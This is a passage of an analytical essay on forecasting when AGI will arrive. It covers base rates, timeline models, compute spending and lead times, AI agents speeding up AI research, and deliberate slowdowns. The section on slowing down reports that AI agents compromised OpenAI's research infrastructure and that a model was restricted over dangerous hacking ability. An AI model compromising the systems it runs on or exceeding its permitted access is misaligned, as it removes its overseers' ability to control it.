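Bergal used conjectures that Wikipedia mentions, some of them centuries old, while djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. This difference can't explain the jump, because the jump appears within djbinder's list alone. Fewer than 32 problems on that list were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is less than one a year, close to what Bergal's rate would predict for 100 problems. Famous problems may attract more attention from AI companies, though, so the rate for ordinary problems has probably risen by less.

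A test that counted the problems AI failed to solve also suggests a large change. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. At a rate of one problem in 170 a year, solving that share would have taken about ten years. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the compute for each result cost $100 to $1,000.

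The old rate measured how quickly a limited number of human mathematicians solved problems. In 2026, the amount of capable effort that people could buy rose enormously, while the problems remained as hard as before. A rate per attempt might have stayed more accurate than a rate per year, but even that is uncertain because AI also brought new abilities.

Davidson's model has the same weakness. His second version assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036, and it doesn't count AI systems that do research themselves. If humans and AI together did as much AI research in 2027 as people had done in the field's whole history, total research would double, which takes about 16 years at the ordinary growth rate of 4.3%. The model would therefore count 2027 as 16 ordinary years, but it would put the chance of AGI in that year at only about 3%, because setting N = 300 means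 assuming that the goal is probably centuries of ordinary work away.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a formal proof. Many of the tasks that AGI would have to do cannot be checked this way, so the sudden change in mathematics is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It is still strong evidence that a rate based on centuries of records can become useless for forecasting within a year.

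### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its dates mainly on trends in AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work substantially. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The 35–65% chance before 2028 is for a later milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder to reach than AGI as Davidson defined it.

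If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, Davidson's yearly rule with N = 300 gives a 1/370 (0.27%) chance that someone builds it in 2027. The new forecast is at least 130 times as high.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways.

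| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic continues on trend | late 2027 |
| Each gain in general AI ability speeds up software research by a growing amount | July or December 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
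| The group's full model, fitted to the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

They also cite a newer, simple model by Davidson, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without needing more hardware. If that is possible, they say, the model implies a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027. So the difference between an 8% chance by 2036 and a date in 2027 comes largely from which evidence a forecaster uses.

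The dates in the table are less independent of one another than they seem, because most of the methods extend a short recent trend and several use data about Anthropic. If METR's estimate is wrong or a trend flattens, several of the dates would move at once.

Some current forecasts are later. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of how forecasters reacted to METR's report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project's own methods give mid-2028 as their most cautious date, based on staff reports of how much AI helps them. This estimate assumes that staff productivity keeps growing at a steady exponential rate. The forecasters note that this may be too conservative, but that staff may exaggerate the help they get.

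Slower growth in resources is another reason to expect a later date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said in February that they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. That would slow progress unless automated research made up the difference. They also found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

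The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in a short time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later. Updating often is a sensible response to new data, but a forecast that moved this far because of one report could move again.

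### Combining base rates with measurement

Davidson offered his 8% estimate as a starting point for people to update, so the events of 2026 don't prove it wrong, but it would be a mistake to keep using it as a final forecast. Its main faults are that it leaves out what AI can already do and allows very little for a sudden change in the speed of research.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the strength of evidence needed to overcome a low starting probability. To raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50%, the evidence has to be about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as it would be otherwise. To raise the chance for 2027 alone from 1/370 to 50%, that ratio has to be 369.

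Evidence that AGI is close may also do little to narrow down the year. With N = 300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 4/373, or 1.1%. Suppose that AI's present abilities are 100 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it arrives later. The chance by 2030 then rises to 52%. But if those abilities are equally likely whichever year from 2027 to 2030 AGI arrives in, the 52% divides almost evenly among the four years, at about 13% each. Distinguishing 2027 from 2030 requires more specific evidence, such as measurements of how fast AI research is speeding up.

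Past forecasts could help with that choice, but their record is mixed. Planners of large programmes usually underestimate how long the work will take, and *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. But Todd scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. There is no good case for adding a standard delay to every AI forecast, but adding one to a company's own announced date is probably justified.

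Base rates are most useful for steps that AI has not yet made faster. Moderna's trials took far longer than the design of its vaccine, so a forecast based only on the speed of design would have been badly wrong about when the vaccine would be ready. How long construction and regulation took in the past is still the best guide to any part of AI development that depends on them. Records of past programmes are also relevant to the November forecast's condition that nobody substantially slows the work on purpose. Congress, for example, voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a decision that no trend in accelerator technology would have predicted.

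## What sets the pace of AI development

The leading AI companies need enormous amounts of construction, as the Manhattan Project did, and depend on experiments whose results nobody can schedule, as fusion researchers do. The main difference from those programmes is that the latest AI model can do part of the work on the next one. In 2026 this greatly sped up some steps but left others, such as building a power station, almost as slow as before.

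### More money than Apollo

In late 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated what such a programme could buy. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of American GDP would have cost about $122 billion a year in 2025, and matching NASA's share at the peak of Apollo, about 0.8%, $244 billion.

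Berg and Ho assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, and that chips would provide 30% more computing power per dollar each year. Those chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations in a 100-day training run. A second estimate, based on the chipmaker Nvidia's expected American sales, was 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which was about 500 times the largest run so far and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

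Private companies now plan to spend more than this hypothetical programme would. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total, up to $740 billion, is three times the Apollo figure and slightly more than Berg and Ho's programme would spend in three years.

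The comparison makes the companies' effort look more concentrated than it is. Some of their spending has nothing to do with AI, and they use many of their chips to answer customers' questions instead of training new models. The companies also divide the chips between rival efforts. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling America's AI chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and bring its growth forward by about a year, without extra money. But a single project would lose the pressure of competition, which very likely sped up the draft of the human genome.

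Money could still limit the pace of AI development. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., 2026). If investors force the companies to cut back, the effect on AI will be delayed, because most of the data centres due to open in 2027 are already under construction.

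### A year for every factor of ten

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that investment in compute would soon grow more slowly. Its argument starts from investors' uncertainty. Nobody knows how much money a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors would rather multiply their spending by ten, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to do it again. The length of each round depends on the lead time, which grows with the size of the investment:

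| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

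Lead time grows by four or five years as investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold each year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times of larger investments.

The main exception to the table is Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI finished in 122 days. Berg and Ho say that even 16 months would normally be very impressive for such a project. Colossus shows that builders can sometimes beat the usual lead time, but they may not be able to do so for every part of the system. Berg and Ho thought power supplies would be harder to speed up than clusters of chips. At the slow end, Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need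 more than 1.5 gigawatts, had an expected lead time of four to five years.

Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase adds about a year, but allows in a closing caveat that it might add only four months "instead of 8 months". The table gives roughly eight months if it stops at upgrading a chip factory, because two years of lead time are then spread over three tenfold increases. The one-year figure therefore depends heavily on the last row, where AI companies need so many chips that someone has to build new factories for them.

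### Construction in 2026

So far, spending has not slowed. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), so their plans for 2026 would raise spending by up to 80%. By late October, these four and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. Such leases show that the companies are being less cautious than Epoch AI expected, because they are not waiting to see the returns on each step before paying for the next.

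This tests the prediction only in part, because the prediction concerned the compute of a single AI company and put most of the delay after 2026. The physical shortages that Epoch AI described have already appeared. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, are limiting growth (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and the agency expects some will never open.

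The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World (2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. Compute can grow faster than that because AI is taking most of the new electricity and newer chips do more with each kilowatt-hour (Berg and Ho assumed an improvement of 40% a year). But spending that rises by 80% a year will not buy 80% more working data centres if the extra money goes on higher prices for scarce equipment.

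Export controls give a rough idea of how much a chip shortage can slow a company down. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for many of these arrangements. The Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm, but if the estimate is roughly right, compute is on the critical path of at least one leading developer.

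### Agents as research staff

AI companies now use AI agents for much of the work their researchers used to do by hand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the agents finish tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied by type of work, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

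Better models might not account for the whole rise, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. Hours of agent activity are an even weaker measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. Researchers did not get 5.7 times as much done, and some complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

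OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. The smaller share for compute suggests that it is scarcer than staff, although the question was hypothetical.

A better test of research skill measures results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a separate coding agent did the programming. Everyone used the same coding agent, and each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

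Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time AI models and people needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the newest models save time mostly by reaching good answers sooner.

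Three other results from *TasteVal* limit what it can show about a whole research programme:

- **Unclear goals.** On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and did not tell the models how they would calculate it. This roughly halved the efficiency of both models they tested, though with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.
- **New ideas.** In 540 of the models' submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments, none had a component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may have been too small to call for it.
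- **Judging noise.** The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

The best public evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its estimate that the rate of progress had doubled persuaded Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts, but that estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

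### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is up to 880,000 hours of work, as many as about 440 people would work in a year at 2,000 hours each.

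The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours do not include part of the search for an approach, much as the three days Moderna spent designing its vaccine did not include the years of research behind it.

Mathematics suits a large team of agents very well. The agents can try rival approaches or work on separate steps of one proof, a failed attempt wastes only compute, and they can use a proof checker to find out which steps are correct. These features probably matter more than the number of agents, as experiments with teams of agents by Kim and colleagues suggest.

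Producing results quickly also creates work for whoever has to check them. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical manuscripts in October, it included computer-checkable versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. The Rundown AI reported that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Other research goals share these features to different degrees:

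| Goal | How well the work divides | How agents can check a result |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Well, if there are several approaches or separate steps | With a proof checker |
| Make a training program run faster | Well, since agents can test many versions | By timing it, in seconds or minutes |
| Find a better way to train models | Partly, because each test needs chips | With small experiments, then a long and expensive run |
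| Choose which safety research to do | Well | Mostly by asking experts, who often disagree |
| Build a data centre | The design divides better than the building work | By building and running it |

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the fourth of these goals, which is choosing safety research. It asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. An experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Stronger models have come out since, but there are still too few clear answers for them to learn from. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that AI's abilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work.

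### When the researchers become ten times faster

Slower steps can limit how much time faster research saves. In an invented example, a company needs 12 months to produce a new model: six to think of improvements and write the code, three for experiments, two for training and one for testing. Its current data centre is too small for the training run, but it has already ordered one twice as large, which will open in month 6.

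At first the data centre causes no delay, because it opens three months before the researchers need it. Then AI agents produce the ideas and code, the largest step, ten times faster, in 0.6 months. With three months of experiments, the design is ready after 3.6 months. But the company still can't start training until the data centre opens at month 6, so the model is ready after nine months and the whole project is only 1.3 times as fast.

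Choosing better experiments doesn't shorten development either. If agents choose them 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, the experiments take 1.3 months and the design is ready after 1.9 months. The model still takes nine months, because the new data centre is now on the critical path.

| Change | Training can start, month | Model ready, month | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
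| Ideas and code ten times faster | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Experiments 2.3 times faster as well | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| New algorithm also halves the compute for training | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The last row shows how better algorithms can make up for scarce compute. If the agents find a way to train the same model with half the compute, the old data centre is large enough and the company no longer has to wait. After that, by Amdahl's law, faster research alone could make the project at most four times as fast, because training and testing still take three months.

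### Can better algorithms replace chips?

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up AI development comes from Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's faster progress, so most of the extra progress must have come from sources such as better algorithms, better data or better-chosen experiments. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up the work further over the next year.

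Agents can also substitute thinking for experiments to some extent. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It then predicted results and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It used experimental compute about 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53% higher total cost, but the efficiency gain was within the range of chance.

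Researchers mostly find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. A method that works in a small test may fail in a large one, and *TasteVal* used a single chip. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more compute, so the agents don't account for the whole increase.

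Some of the steps in testing an algorithm at full scale also have to happen in order. Berg and Ho point out that before a very large training run, a company makes a series of smaller ones to find problems early. They suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. More chips would let a company run several tests of the same size at once, but it would still have to learn from each size before moving to the next.

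The most important open question about the pace of AI is probably how far algorithms can replace chips. METR's findings support the view that they can for a while, at least on tasks with clear answers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore knows that METR saw no barrier in the coming year, but cannot check how hard a barrier would have been to detect.

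### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to slow AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI restored the system with extra restrictions, so teams also had to change how they worked.

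A second restriction shows why slowing one model may not slow a company. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and moved work on it into more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to this kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Teams moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Those models may be less capable, but experiments on them can still produce ideas that help with the next Astra.

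Delaying a release has a similar weakness, because it postpones public access to a model but does little to delay the model's existence. The company can still use the model to speed up research. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies were holding back models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is right because the model still exists and the company can still use it. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether the arrival of AGI means the first working system or the first one on sale.

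If one company pauses alone and its rivals carry on at the same pace, it can delay AGI by no more than its lead over the nearest rival. A company that is four months ahead and pauses for a year would delay AGI by four months, and the rival would build it. This may be why company leaders have asked the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in September, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same month.

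On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure was perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A limit on the wrong measure might change how companies improve their models without slowing them down.

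Laws could bind companies that refuse to join, but they also take time to pass and come into force. A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028. That is after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers.

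If limits of this kind took hold, safety research would be on the critical path. A company with a finished model but no convincing safeguards would have to wait, just as the company in the invented example had to wait for its data centre. OpenAI increased its work on safety and alignment by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Agents can help with the parts that a computer can check, but they are worse than experienced researchers at judging which safety projects are worth doing. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, safety research would take a larger share of the total time.
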